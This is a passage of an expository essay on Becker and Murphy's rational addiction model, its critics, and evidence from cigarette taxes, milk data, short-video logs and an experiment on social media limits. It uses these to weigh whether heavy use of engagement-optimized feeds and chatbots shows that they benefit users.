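# Becker and Murphy's rational addiction model and engagement-optimizing AI

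## The theory: addiction as a forward-looking choice

Rational addiction is an economic theory of habit-forming consumption. It holds that a person can foresee where a habit leads, including the harm, and take it up anyway because the whole course looks better than the alternatives. Becker and Murphy, both at the University of Chicago, gave the theory its standard form in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They wrote that people get addicted not only to drugs but also to work, eating, music, television, religion and other people.

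The theory is relevant to products that did not exist in 1988. Suppose a company tunes a social media feed or an AI chatbot by engagement optimization, which means choosing what the system shows or says to maximize measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. Critics call the product addictive. The company answers that its users are free to leave but keep coming back, so it must be giving them what they want. That answer looks weak on its face, because smokers keep coming back too, but Becker and Murphy offer the strongest economic case for it. If even a smoker's next cigarette can be a reasoned choice, then heavy use of a feed is still some evidence of what is good for the user.

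The company is relying on revealed preference, which means inferring what people prefer from what they choose and often, from that, what is good for them. Economists represent preferences by utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes better, and a rational consumer picks the option with the highest utility. When a choice has effects over several years, the consumer adds them up, discounting later effects by giving them less weight. At a discount rate of 0.2 a year, a harm five years away counts about 37 percent as much as the same harm today.

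Habits are hard to fit into this scheme because a person's tastes seem to change between year one and year five. To address this, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as fixed and explain changes in behavior by changes in prices, incomes and skills. They argued that someone who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it because listening builds a skill, or "consumption capital", that makes later listening more rewarding. In their account, heroin has the opposite effect and runs the capital down. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the capacity to get it from the drug, so the same euphoria takes more heroin, and use can rise even as euphoria falls.

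They treated advertising similarly, arguing that it changes what people believe a product will do for them, "correctly or incorrectly", rather than creating wants. This qualification matters because a choice based on a false belief reveals little about what is good for the chooser.

### The model

Becker and Murphy kept the fixed tastes and simplified the rest. At any moment a person's utility is u(y, c, S). Here c is current consumption of the good in question, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the stock of consumption capital, now simply a running total of past use that fades over time. The stock changes according to

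dS/dt = c − δS

so that use adds to it and δ is the rate at which past use wears off. With δ = 0.4 a year, someone who stops altogether loses about a third of the stock in the first year and 86 percent of it in five. The person chooses a whole path of consumption to maximize lifetime utility,

U = ∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

where σ is the discount rate, subject to a lifetime budget. The stock can affect the budget too, because heavy drinking may cost a person earnings. The person can also spend money on wearing the stock down faster. "Rational" here means consistent maximization of this kind, and it includes time consistency: wanting, when the moment comes, what one earlier planned to do at that moment.

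For a forward-looking consumer, the full price of a unit is its market price plus the money value of the future harm from consuming it now, or minus that of the future benefit. Consuming one more unit adds one unit to the stock, and that addition fades at a rate of 0.4 a year in this example. If each unit of stock does $1 of harm a year and the consumer discounts the future at 0.2 a year, the future harm adds 1/(0.4 + 0.2), or about $1.67, to the price. For a more impatient consumer, with a discount rate of 0.6, it adds only $1. A free app also has a full price, made up of the user's time and the habit's later effects on the user.

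An addiction is harmful if a larger stock of past consumption lowers later utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them, as with jogging or religion. Harmful addictions therefore show a form of tolerance, meaning that the same amount satisfies less after heavier past use. Reinforcement means that greater consumption now raises consumption later. A drug can show both tolerance and reinforcement, because a larger stock can lower a person's overall well-being while raising the value of the next dose.

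Becker and Murphy define addiction by reinforcement. A person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now increases his or her future consumption. The definition does not require harm or compulsion, and it applies to a particular person and good, so liquor or gambling may be addictive for one person but not for another.

To find out when the definition applies, they approximate utility and earnings by quadratic functions and set the interest rate equal to the discount rate. The coefficient α_cS measures how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of one more unit of consumption, roughly the strength of the craving. The coefficient α_SS, which is negative, measures how quickly the effects of the stock worsen as the stock grows. Now give the person one more unit of stock. The next unit of consumption becomes more attractive by α_cS. It also becomes more costly, because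 its after-effects will land on top of a larger stock. The added cost starts at −α_SS and then shrinks, since the extra stock fades at rate δ, the trace of today's consumption fades at rate δ as well, and the person discounts at rate σ. Summed over the future it comes to −α_SS/(σ + 2δ). Consumption rises with the stock when the craving outweighs this cost, which is to say when

(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

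Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity, meaning that consuming more now leads a person to consume more later. The condition is easier to meet when the person is impatient or when the effects of past consumption fade quickly, because future harm then weighs less in the person's choice.

Take σ = 0.2, δ = 0.4 and α_SS = −0.25, and let α_cc, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, be −1. Then σ + 2δ equals 1, and the good is addictive once α_cS exceeds 0.25. How the addiction develops depends on a second quantity,

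B = δ(σ + δ) + α_SS/α_cc + (σ + 2δ)α_cS/α_cc

which in this example is 0.49 − α_cS. With B above zero there is a steady level of use to which the person returns after a disturbance. With B below zero the person moves further and further away from the steady level.

| α_cS | B | Extra use per year from one more unit of stock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.05 | Not addictive |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | Addictive but stable |
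| 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.28 | Strongly addictive, still stable |
| 0.495 | −0.005 | 0.43 | Unstable |

The third column explains the last row. A unit of stock fades at 0.4 a year. If it prompts 0.28 units of extra use, the stock still returns to its steady level, but slowly. Any deviation takes more than five years to halve, compared with two years when α_cS is 0.3. If it prompts 0.43 units, the extra use adds more to the stock than fades. Use then keeps rising or, for a person who starts below the steady level, falls to zero.

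If the consumer in the first row were more impatient, with σ at 0.6 instead of 0.2 and everything else unchanged, the left side of the condition would be 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28. That exceeds 0.25, so the same good would now be addictive.

The theory sets no upper limit on σ, which is a weakness. Becker and Murphy concede that someone who ignores the future entirely fits their definition of a rational consumer, and they ask whether such a person should be called rational. They respond by reinterpreting σ as a reflection of limited lifespan. For people who do not otherwise discount the future, σ is roughly one divided by the years they have left to live. This may work for old people, but it doesn't explain a high σ in an impatient teenager, who has many years left.

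### Prices, quitting and shocks

The model predicts that this consumer differs most clearly from one who acts only on habit in how they respond to future price changes. Suppose the government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year. A smoker who plans ahead expects to smoke less then, and a large stock is worth less, or hurts more, to someone who smokes little. The smoker therefore has less reason to build up the stock today and cuts down before the price rises. A smoker who follows habit without looking ahead cuts down only when the price rises. The effect grows with the length of the warning, because the smoker has more time to run the stock down.

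Permanent price changes take full effect gradually. A higher price reduces use a little, which shrinks the stock, and the smaller stock reduces use further. In the example, with α_cS at 0.3, about 87 percent of the eventual response to a permanent price change comes at once. At 0.45 only 31 percent does, but the eventual response is nearly five times as large as at 0.3. Stigler and Becker had earlier concluded that taxes on harmful addictive goods mostly take money from addicts without much reducing their use. In Becker and Murphy's 1988 paper, by contrast, strong addiction makes long-run demand more responsive to price, and addicts seem unresponsive only when their use is measured too soon after the price changes.

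Becker and Murphy also offered evidence that smokers weigh distant harm. They cited an estimate that per capita cigarette consumption in the United States was 34 percent lower eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. They took this to refute the view that most smokers are myopic. The estimate is evidence against complete myopia, but it does not establish time consistency, because a smoker who gives some weight to lung cancer and still breaks every plan to quit would also smoke less on learning of the risk.

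In the theory, strong addictions end abruptly. When the craving term is large enough (above 0.5 in the example), the best plan no longer changes smoothly with the stock. The person does best to keep consuming heavily if the stock is just above a critical level and to stop if it is just below. A small event can therefore lead the person to quit "cold turkey", accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy conclude that weak will isn't needed to explain why heavy smokers quit all at once. They explain binges with a similar argument that uses two stocks, an appetite that fades fast and a body weight that fades slowly. Eating increases both, and the appetite leads the person to eat more until the weight eventually leads them to eat less. The person cycles between overeating and dieting while still following the plan.

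A temporary shock can cause a permanent addiction if the model has two steady levels of use, a low unstable one and a high stable one. A slight departure from the quadratic form produces these two levels. A person whose stock is below the unstable level drifts toward abstinence. Peer pressure, or being sent to the war in Vietnam, can raise that person's demand for a while, which increases use and builds the stock. If the stock has passed the unstable level by the time the shock ends, use drops briefly, then climbs to the high level and stays there. Most American veterans who became addicted in Vietnam gave up drugs after coming home, as Becker and Murphy acknowledge, but many did not.

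### What the theory implies about welfare

If a consumer is informed and time-consistent, a habit is the best option available in their circumstances, so taking away the addictive good leaves them worse off. Stigler and Becker explicitly concluded that a heroin user who accurately foresees the consequences has higher utility than if somebody prevented the use. They explained in a footnote that "harmful" describes what consumption does to later capital and does not mean that the addict is unwise. On this view, taxes and bans should correct harm to other people, and governments should otherwise only make sure consumers know the facts. The addict's own cirrhosis does not justify a tax, because the addict has already counted it in the full price. The model therefore has no "internalities", later critics' term for costs that people impose on their own future and fail to weigh when choosing.

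Applied to a feed, the argument implies that a cap on daily use would simply harm heavy users. But it supports less than the company needs. The welfare claim compares having the product with losing it, for a person who already has a certain stock. It does not compare that person with someone who never acquired the stock. In a harmful addiction, an outside event that increases the stock raises use and lowers lifetime utility. The soldier who comes home addicted consumes more and is worse off than he would have been without the war. So even among perfectly rational users, a rise in use is not evidence of a rise in well-being. Their choices show at most that, given their current stock, they would rather keep the product.

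### Unhappy addicts and divided selves

The economist Gordon Winston objected in 1980 that the approach implies addicts are happy, when real ones are often discontented and depressed. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, for instance after a death or a divorce, and that they would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. The reply succeeds as a defense of the model's logic, and it could go further. In a harmful addiction the stock itself lowers utility, so a person can become miserable even while following the best path open to them, and we can't tell from misery alone whether an addict is rational.

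Regret is harder to accommodate. Addicts often say they would like to stop, yet carry on. Skog (2012) points out in *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction* that this seems to fail the minimum test of rationality, which is that people act according to their preferences. Becker and Murphy compare the smoker who wants to quit but cannot with single people who want to marry but cannot. They say both will act once they find a way to raise the long-term benefits sufficiently above the short-term costs. Until then, the smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time while searching for a method that works. This is a fair account of some failed attempts to quit. On this account, "I want to quit" means something like "I wish quitting were easier", which is surely what some smokers mean.

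The theory fits badly with a smoker whom the economist Thomas Schelling had already described in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980). The smoker grinds his cigarettes down the disposal, swearing never again to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out looking for a store that is still open. Prices have not changed in those three hours, and he has learned nothing new about lung cancer. Impatience does not explain the trip well either. Schelling calculated that it would require a discount rate on the order of 100 percent an hour, and that rate would have to be absent while the smoker was destroying the cigarettes.

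In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) says that in all such cases a person's preference about an act is different at the time of acting from what it was beforehand, and the person would have settled the matter differently in advance if that had been possible. He distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood. Someone who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally books a hotel room with a television, because tonight's wishes are the ones that ought to count. A person with a problem of self-command also expects to want to watch, and therefore asks for a room without one. Schelling would pay extra to have the set disconnected. He remarked that Stigler and Becker's formulation "denies the phenomenon I discuss".

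The disconnected television and the enforced screen time limit are commitment devices, tools people use to restrict their own later choices. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the practice with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. In Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) reports it, people commit themselves when they act now to reduce the alternatives open to them later. A consistent maximizer has no use for this, because he or she will take only the options that belong to the best plan, and the others do no harm. Yet people will give up money to restrict themselves. Schelling points to Christmas savings accounts, which sometimes earned less interest than ordinary ones but attracted depositors because the bank made it harder for them to withdraw their own money.

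Becker and Murphy knew this literature and answered it briefly. They wrote that other writers describe rival personalities fighting for control, with the sober one joining Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other, whereas in their own model present and future behavior belong to one consistent plan. This reply describes the disagreement but doesn't settle it. They could have added that their model explains some of this behavior. Their consumer is willing to pay to wear the stock down faster, so a smoking clinic makes sense as a treatment. But the model can't explain why someone would pay to have a working television disconnected unless its utility function includes a cost of resisting temptation, which the 1988 version does not. Yuengert, an economist at Pepperdine University, grants that the theory has modest success in explaining addictive behavior but argues that it fails to explain what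 addicts do to limit their own options.

None of this shows that the self who wants to quit is the one to believe. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy for a drunk who demands his car keys, but much harder for a woman who starves herself to be thin and occasionally gives in and eats a good meal. Schelling thought that some attempts to quit smoking are so sure to fail that giving in is better. He also admitted that his writing about getting up in the morning was biased, because he wrote only when he was awake and the self that preferred to stay in bed had no say. A user's request for a screen time limit is therefore evidence against reading heavy use as a settled preference, but it does not prove that the heavy use is a mistake.

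*Getting hooked* (Elster and Skog, 1999) agrees with Becker that addicts make choices and respond to incentives rather than being helpless before their urges, but it disputes his further claim that addiction results from rational choice. Addicts would respond to incentives on either view, so a fall in smoking after a tax rise doesn't show which is right. The disagreement is about whether people respond now to prices they expect later, and whether they keep the plans they make or give in to present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight against all later times.

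## Evidence from consumption records: cigarettes, milk and short videos

Becker and Murphy's prediction that smokers cut down before an expected price rise gave economists a way to look for foresight in ordinary sales records. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tried it first, with cigarette sales and prices in the US states from 1955 to 1985. In the simplest version of their equation, the stock wears off completely within a year, and consumption in year t is

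C_t = θC_{t−1} + dθC_{t+1} − θ₁P_t + a constant

where P_t is the price and d is the discount factor, the weight a consumer gives to next year relative to this year. Last year's smoking enters through the stock it left behind, and next year's through the smoker's plans. For a smoker who never looks ahead, the term with C_{t+1} drops out.

Someone with a lasting taste for cigarettes smokes a lot every year, so this year's smoking would be correlated with next year's even if nobody planned ahead. Becker and colleagues therefore used only the part of next year's smoking that they could predict from prices. In effect, they asked whether people smoke less this year when prices will be higher next year. People did smoke less, and the long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, as one would expect of an addictive good. Becker and colleagues concluded only that the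 results "tend to support" the model.

Other economists repeated the test on cigarettes, alcohol and other drugs, mostly with similar results. Then Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), asked how smokers could have known next year's prices. They checked state legislative histories and found that legislators had enacted only 8 of 160 tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. Thirty-six took effect in the month they passed. The sales figures were also a poor measure of smoking, because they recorded shipments from wholesalers to retailers, and people who expect a price rise may stock up.

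Cause and effect could also run the other way. If manufacturers or state governments raise prices where smoking is already declining, low smoking this year will precede high prices next year even if no smoker looks ahead. To check this, Gruber and Köszegi extended the data to 1997, replaced prices with taxes and allowed each state its own trend. The coefficient on next year's tax had the opposite sign from the earlier price coefficient, so a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year. The working-paper version, *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2000), also reports the result for prices, where the coefficient kept its sign but shrank below its standard error. The effect of the current price remained in both cases, so the data were good enough to detect an ordinary response to price.

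Even before these corrections, the estimates fit the theory poorly. The coefficient on next year's smoking was only about a third of that on last year's. Taken literally, that makes d about one third, which means smokers discount the future at 200 percent a year.

### Taxes announced in advance

Gruber and Köszegi then designed a better test, using the months between the enactment of a cigarette tax and the day it took effect, when smokers could know about the increase but did not yet have to pay it. They measured consumption with birth records, which since 1989 have included how much each mother smokes. With about 4 million births a year, they could track smoking month by month in most states.

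The mothers did cut down early, smoking about 1.8 percent less for every 10 percent that a pending tax was going to add to the price. The total reduction reached about 3.6 percent after the tax took effect, so roughly half the response came beforehand. When the two economists allowed for state trends, the early effect was still about 80 percent as large. Manufacturers do not seem to have caused the early drop by raising prices ahead of the tax. In May 1997, for example, Alaska enacted a 70-cent tax increase to start in October, and prices rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth.

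Sales moved in the opposite direction. Before California's tax rose from 10 to 35 cents in January 1989, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to around 6. This also shows foresight, but only the kind people show when they fill the car before petrol goes up. Smoking less in advance makes sense only for people who understand that today's cigarettes will make next month's harder to give up.

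The birth records are therefore good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future. However, the estimate is a little over twice its standard error and comes from women who had just given birth, who may not be typical smokers. It also concerns foresight over at most seven months, the longest wait between enactment and effect, but Becker and Murphy's welfare argument requires that smokers give proper weight to lung cancer decades away.

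### The milk problem

The standard test can also misclassify goods that nobody regards as addictive. When Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to Canadian data in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, it classified milk, eggs and oranges as rationally addictive, and milk as more addictive than cigarettes.

To find out why, they generated artificial data from consumers who respond only to the current price but whose demand drifts slowly from year to year. The test often indicated rational addiction in these data too. When consumption drifts slowly, next year's figure is close to this year's and helps to predict it, whatever causes the drift. Using prices to isolate the planned part of next year's consumption should remove this effect, but it fails if even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that researchers will often be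 unable to use national time series to distinguish rational addiction from slow drift in consumption.

Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blamed the equation instead of the theory. The consumer's best path satisfies the equation that includes next year's consumption, but so do other paths, including some on which consumption explodes. They solved the model for the best path itself, which gave an equation in which this year's consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, present and future prices, but not on next year's consumption. When they tested the new equation on artificial data, persistence in consumption did not show up as foresight. They then applied it to the same Canadian records.

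| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but next year's price has an effect clearly different from zero only for cigarettes. The milk result is uncertain, because the estimated effect of next year's price is imprecise and twice the size of the one for cigarettes. However, people appear to drink more milk when its price is about to rise, whereas the model predicts that they would consume less of an addictive good. The cigarette result still relies on annual national sales data and assumes that smokers know next year's price, so Gruber and Köszegi's earlier objections apply to it. The birth records remain stronger evidence that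 smokers look ahead.

### Present bias

A smoker can look ahead and still fail to do what he or she planned. Gruber and Köszegi showed this by keeping Becker and Murphy's stock and changing only how the smoker weighs the future. At time t their smoker maximizes

u_t + β(d·u_{t+1} + d²·u_{t+2} + …)

where u is utility in each period and β is below 1. With β equal to 1 this is Becker and Murphy's consumer, and a lower β means stronger present bias.

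Suppose β is 0.7, d is 1, and a cigarette gives pleasure worth 8 at once and does harm worth 10 later. When the smoker thinks today about tomorrow's cigarette, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so they count as 5.6 and 7, and the smoker decides not to have it. Tomorrow the pleasure is immediate and counts as 8, while the harm still counts as 7, so the smoker smokes it. A sophisticated smoker, unlike a naive one, expects to change their mind and may look for a commitment device.

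This smoker also responds to future prices, because β reduces the weight of the future without removing it. The smoker has the same reason to cut down before a price rise as in the 1988 model, but the good has to be somewhat more addictive for that reason to outweigh the temptation to smoke while cigarettes are cheap. Present bias also makes addiction easier to acquire, because the craving needed for adjacent complementarity is proportional to β in this version. With β at 0.7, a good can be addictive with a craving 30 percent weaker than it would need without present bias.

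Economists could estimate β by comparing how smokers respond to price rises one month and two months away. Gruber and Köszegi could not, because their estimate was barely precise enough even when they pooled all the waiting periods. They could rule out smokers who ignore the future, but could not distinguish Becker and Murphy's smoker from one who breaks every plan.

Rational smokers and present-biased smokers call for very different policies. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and at standard valuations of life that loss is worth $30.45 per pack, about 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to other people. Becker and Murphy's smoker takes the whole loss into account when deciding to smoke. Gruber and Köszegi describe the whole $30 as an internality, although their smoker ignores only part of it. They set β, which measures present bias, at 0.9 over a month, so their smoker ignores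 a tenth of the loss, or about $3 per pack.

The best tax is somewhat lower than $3, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes less today to restrain his or her later selves. It ranges from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how fast the stock fades and how strongly it drives further smoking. The lowest figures hold only if smoking keeps falling long after a tax rise, but it actually settled quickly, so the two economists put the minimum at about $1. This tax would be added to any tax for harm to others. State and federal taxes together averaged 65 cents at the time. The result depends heavily on β, and the extra tax is zero if β is 1. The economists based their value of β on a cautious reading of laboratory studies and did not estimate it from smokers.

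The calculation also favors the self who wants to quit, since it values the outcome using the smoker's long-run preferences. Gruber and Köszegi argue that smokers would use those preferences if they voted today on a tax starting tomorrow. They add that a small tax does not require choosing between the selves, at least if the government returns the revenue. Each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less than planned and gains more from the restraint the tax puts on all later selves. This is a good answer to the question of which self to trust, but it works only for small taxes and only if present bias is real.

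### Do smokers keep their plans?

Smokers' forecasts of their own quitting suggest present bias. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to stop were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74 percent) as those who expected to continue (72 percent). Teenagers might be wrong because they don't know how hard quitting is, rather than because of present bias. But adults have had more chance to learn, and the average American smoker in 1993 still tried to quit every eight and a half months, with more than half of serious attempts failing within a week.

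In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), Gruber and Köszegi cite a further test by Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan. Becker and Murphy's smoker is worse off when cigarette taxes rise, whereas a present-biased smoker may be better off because the tax helps them smoke less. In American survey data, higher cigarette taxes raised the reported well-being of smokers but not of other people. This favors present bias but isn't conclusive, because even a time-consistent smoker trades later well-being for earlier pleasure. Such a smoker might feel better some years after a tax rise even if it had reduced their total well-being over a lifetime.

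The best evidence against naive present bias comes from Russia. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, followed 5,789 smokers through yearly surveys between 2006 and 2018. If smokers had this bias, their smoking in a given year should be linked less strongly to the next year's smoking than to the previous year's, by more than ordinary discounting can explain. They found practically no such extra gap and estimated an unremarkable discount rate of 8.9 percent a year.

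The test probably could not have detected much. It allows for ordinary discounting by using the estimated effects of last year's and next year's prices, and each estimate has a standard error about half its size. The test also does not cover sophisticated smokers, as Piccoli and Tiezzi acknowledge. A survey that asks about smoking once a year is poorly suited to studying resolutions that last three hours, like the one made by Schelling's smoker.

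Two other models explain broken resolutions without present bias. In Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), a cue such as the smell of smoke can put people into a "hot" state in which they take the drug regardless of preference. Use in that state is a mistake, so it isn't evidence of what is good for the user. In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Harmful Addiction* (2007), resisting an available temptation takes effort, and past use increases the effort required. Economists can still infer what is good for addicts from their choices, as long as those include choices about which options to have available. In this model, a tax on a drug makes addicts worse off because the drug still tempts them and costs more, while a ban may help them.

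Users of a feed make similar advance choices when they decide whether to keep the app on their phone or pay for a screen time limit. Experiments can measure these choices better than consumption records can.

### Short videos

Video feeds charge no money, so researchers have no price series to work with, but they do have very detailed records of use. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a utility function in the style of Becker and Murphy to two sets of viewing logs. One covers 10,000 volunteers and about 1.02 million interactions on a Chinese short-video platform, and the other covers 1,411 users of the Kuaishou app. For each video they estimated

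utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of time spent on the current video and T is a stock built from time spent on earlier ones. A positive w means that past watching makes present watching more rewarding, which is reinforcement.

They found a positive w in both datasets. They took a/b as the duration of the addictive phase, after which fatigue sets in, and estimated it at 6.7 minutes for the first group and 4.9 for the second. They found almost no such pattern in shopping data from Taobao. Using the Taobao data is a little like testing milk, but the logs record advertisements shown and clicked, which are not a close match for watching videos.

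Xu and colleagues measured "utility" as the predicted probability of a click plus the share of the video watched, because the logs do not record how much anyone enjoyed or benefited from a video. Watch time is therefore on both sides of the equation, and someone who watches more of a given video automatically gets a higher "utility" from it. A company that used the result to show that watching is good for users would be arguing in a circle.

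The stock also differs considerably from Becker and Murphy's. It resets to zero after any break of more than an hour, and the weights fall so steeply that a single video typically makes up about nine tenths of it. A habit that brings people back every evening for a year would not show up. Mood could produce a positive w without any habit, which is the same problem as with milk but on a scale of minutes. A user who is relaxed, or who has come across a run of good videos, will watch several to the end, and this would tend to make w positive.

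The equation also could not have revealed a harmful addiction. With w positive, a larger stock always raises utility, so any addiction the equation detects is beneficial by Becker and Murphy's definition. The "duration", a/b, has little to do with addiction because it does not include w. It is the point at which more time on one video stops adding to the score of a user with no stock. Xu and colleagues note that their figures agree with an earlier finding that students watched for 5.63 minutes at a time, but those students were watching video lectures.

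Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate viewers, using the fitted equation as its reward, and gave it sessions reordered to mix the categories of video more evenly. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. The simulator had predicted real watch times better than models trained in other ways, but it was tested only on videos in the order that people had seen them. No one watched the reordered feed. More variety may well shorten sessions, but finding out would take a trial with real users. They suggest that platforms could also use the simulator to keep adults coming back over the long term without burning them out, which is a natural use for a model that predicts engagement.

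The exercise doesn't test foresight, because viewers who never think beyond the current video could have produced all of these logs. To repeat the cigarette tax test on a feed, researchers would have to tell users that watching will cost them more next month and measure how much they watch before then.

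## Evidence from randomized experiments: social media and chatbots

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran this test on social media in *Digital Addiction*. In the spring of 2020, they told a random quarter of about 2,000 American adults that in three weeks they would start earning money for using certain apps less. The experiment avoids two problems in the cigarette studies. Participants knew about the price change, because they had to correctly answer a question about whether they would get the bonus. The price change was also assigned at random, so it could not be a response to falling demand. The economists could also ask people to predict their own use and offer them limits on it, which is impossible with old sales records.

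The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. Each participant installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

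The bonus paid people $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. Each hour on the apps therefore cost them $2.50 in lost bonus money.

The model behind the experiment keeps Becker and Murphy's stock but counts time in three-week periods:

S_{t+1} = ρ(S_t + x_t)

where x_t is use in period t and ρ is the share of the stock that survives into the next period. Allcott and colleagues added two ways of departing from the 1988 consumer. One is temptation: when the moment comes, each hour of use seems worth γ dollars more than it did in advance, which has much the same effect as present bias. The other is projection bias, which here means acting as if use did not build a habit. Its strength, α, runs from 0 for someone who takes full account of the habit to 1 for someone who ignores it. With γ and α both at zero, the model reduces to Becker and Murphy's.

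### The bonus and the weeks before it

While the bonus was in force, people offered it used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39 percent reduction. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which is good evidence of habit. Allcott and colleagues estimate that an extra minute of use a day for three weeks leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three.

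A person who planned ahead would have started cutting down before the bonus began, because an hour of use during the three weeks of warning would lead to about 20 more minutes of use in the bonus period and lose them roughly 85 cents. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the full price of that hour had already risen by 85 cents. Allcott and colleagues calculated that a consumer with full foresight would have used the apps 16.1 fewer minutes a day in response. Participants cut their use by 1.96 minutes a day, 12 percent of the predicted reduction.

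The 1.96-minute cut comes from the second half of the warning period. Over the whole period the cut was 5.1 minutes, but most of it came in the first half, whereas someone planning ahead would cut most just before the bonus starts. The bonus group had also used the apps slightly less in the days before they heard about the bonus, which suggests some of the early difference was chance. Even 5.1 minutes is about a third of the predicted response.

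In Gruber and Köszegi's birth records, about half of pregnant smokers' response to a tax came before it took effect, a much larger share than among the participants here. Part of the difference is that those taxes were permanent, and a planner has less reason to prepare for a bonus that lasts three weeks. By the model's figures, less than a third of the response to the bonus should have come early, but the participants' share was well below that too.

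### Knowing about a habit and ignoring it

Participants knew that their use was habit-forming, so unawareness does not explain why they failed to cut down. They predicted that the bonus would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and the actual reduction was 56. Just before the bonus began, they predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments stopped, and if anything they overestimated how much lower. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate prediction, which gave them a reason to be careful.

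Allcott and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of a habit and still consume as if they were not paying attention to it. This can happen because a survey question about next month makes people think about next month, but nothing prompts someone deciding whether to open Instagram tonight to consider that the next half hour will slightly increase next month's craving. Allcott and colleagues compare the finding with evidence that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day, even though they presumably know that the weather will change.

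On the central estimate, participants took account of about 10 percent of the habit, but the data are compatible with anything from none of it to about 40 percent. That rules out full foresight. It doesn't show that people with much more to lose, such as smokers, would be equally shortsighted, because 85 cents an hour may not have been worth thinking about.

Still, the finding undermines the welfare argument for heavy use, which assumes that users count the habit's future effects in the full price. If they leave out most of those effects, there is an internality even without temptation. The experiment cannot show whether the neglected effect is a harm or a benefit, because Allcott and colleagues could not estimate how the stock of past use directly affects well-being. Someone who overlooks the friendships that an online group will bring, for example, uses it too little.

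### Limits that people set for themselves

The economists also gave a random 60 percent of participants a commitment device. Phone Dashboard let them set a daily limit for each app, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, the app closed. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, others had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

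Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent set one that would have constrained their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the tool reduced use of the six kinds of app by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone, so total screen time fell by less.

Participants then chose repeatedly between keeping the tool for three weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. On average they would forgo $4.20 to keep it, whereas Becker and Murphy's consumer would pay nothing for it. About 42 percent of the participants who had the tool would also pay nothing.

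Some people may have set limits to please the researchers, because the surveys asked about their ideal screen time and walked them through setting limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. But a wish to please would probably have worn off, and the tool was still cutting use by 19 minutes a day in the final week, nine weeks after the last survey that guided people through setting limits. The low demand for such tools outside the experiment is harder to explain. Only 5 percent of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. The others may not have known about the tools or may have found them too easy to evade, or most people may not mind their overuse enough to act.

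People without the tool or the bonus underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though each survey reminded them of their recent use. So they were mostly, but not fully, aware of the temptation they would face.

### From 22 minutes to 48

The study's most quoted result is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This number comes from the model, which adds the effect of habit to the effect of the limit tool.

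The calculation starts with the tool's effect in its first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day, and assumes that the tool removed all temptation. Lower use then shrinks the stock, and the smaller stock reduces use further. With ρ at about 0.30, each minute of daily use that a person keeps up indefinitely supports 0.43 units of stock. Each unit of stock adds 1.15 minutes of use. Every minute removed therefore takes away another 0.49 minutes, which takes away a further 0.24, and so on. The total is

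24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

which is 31 percent of the original 153.

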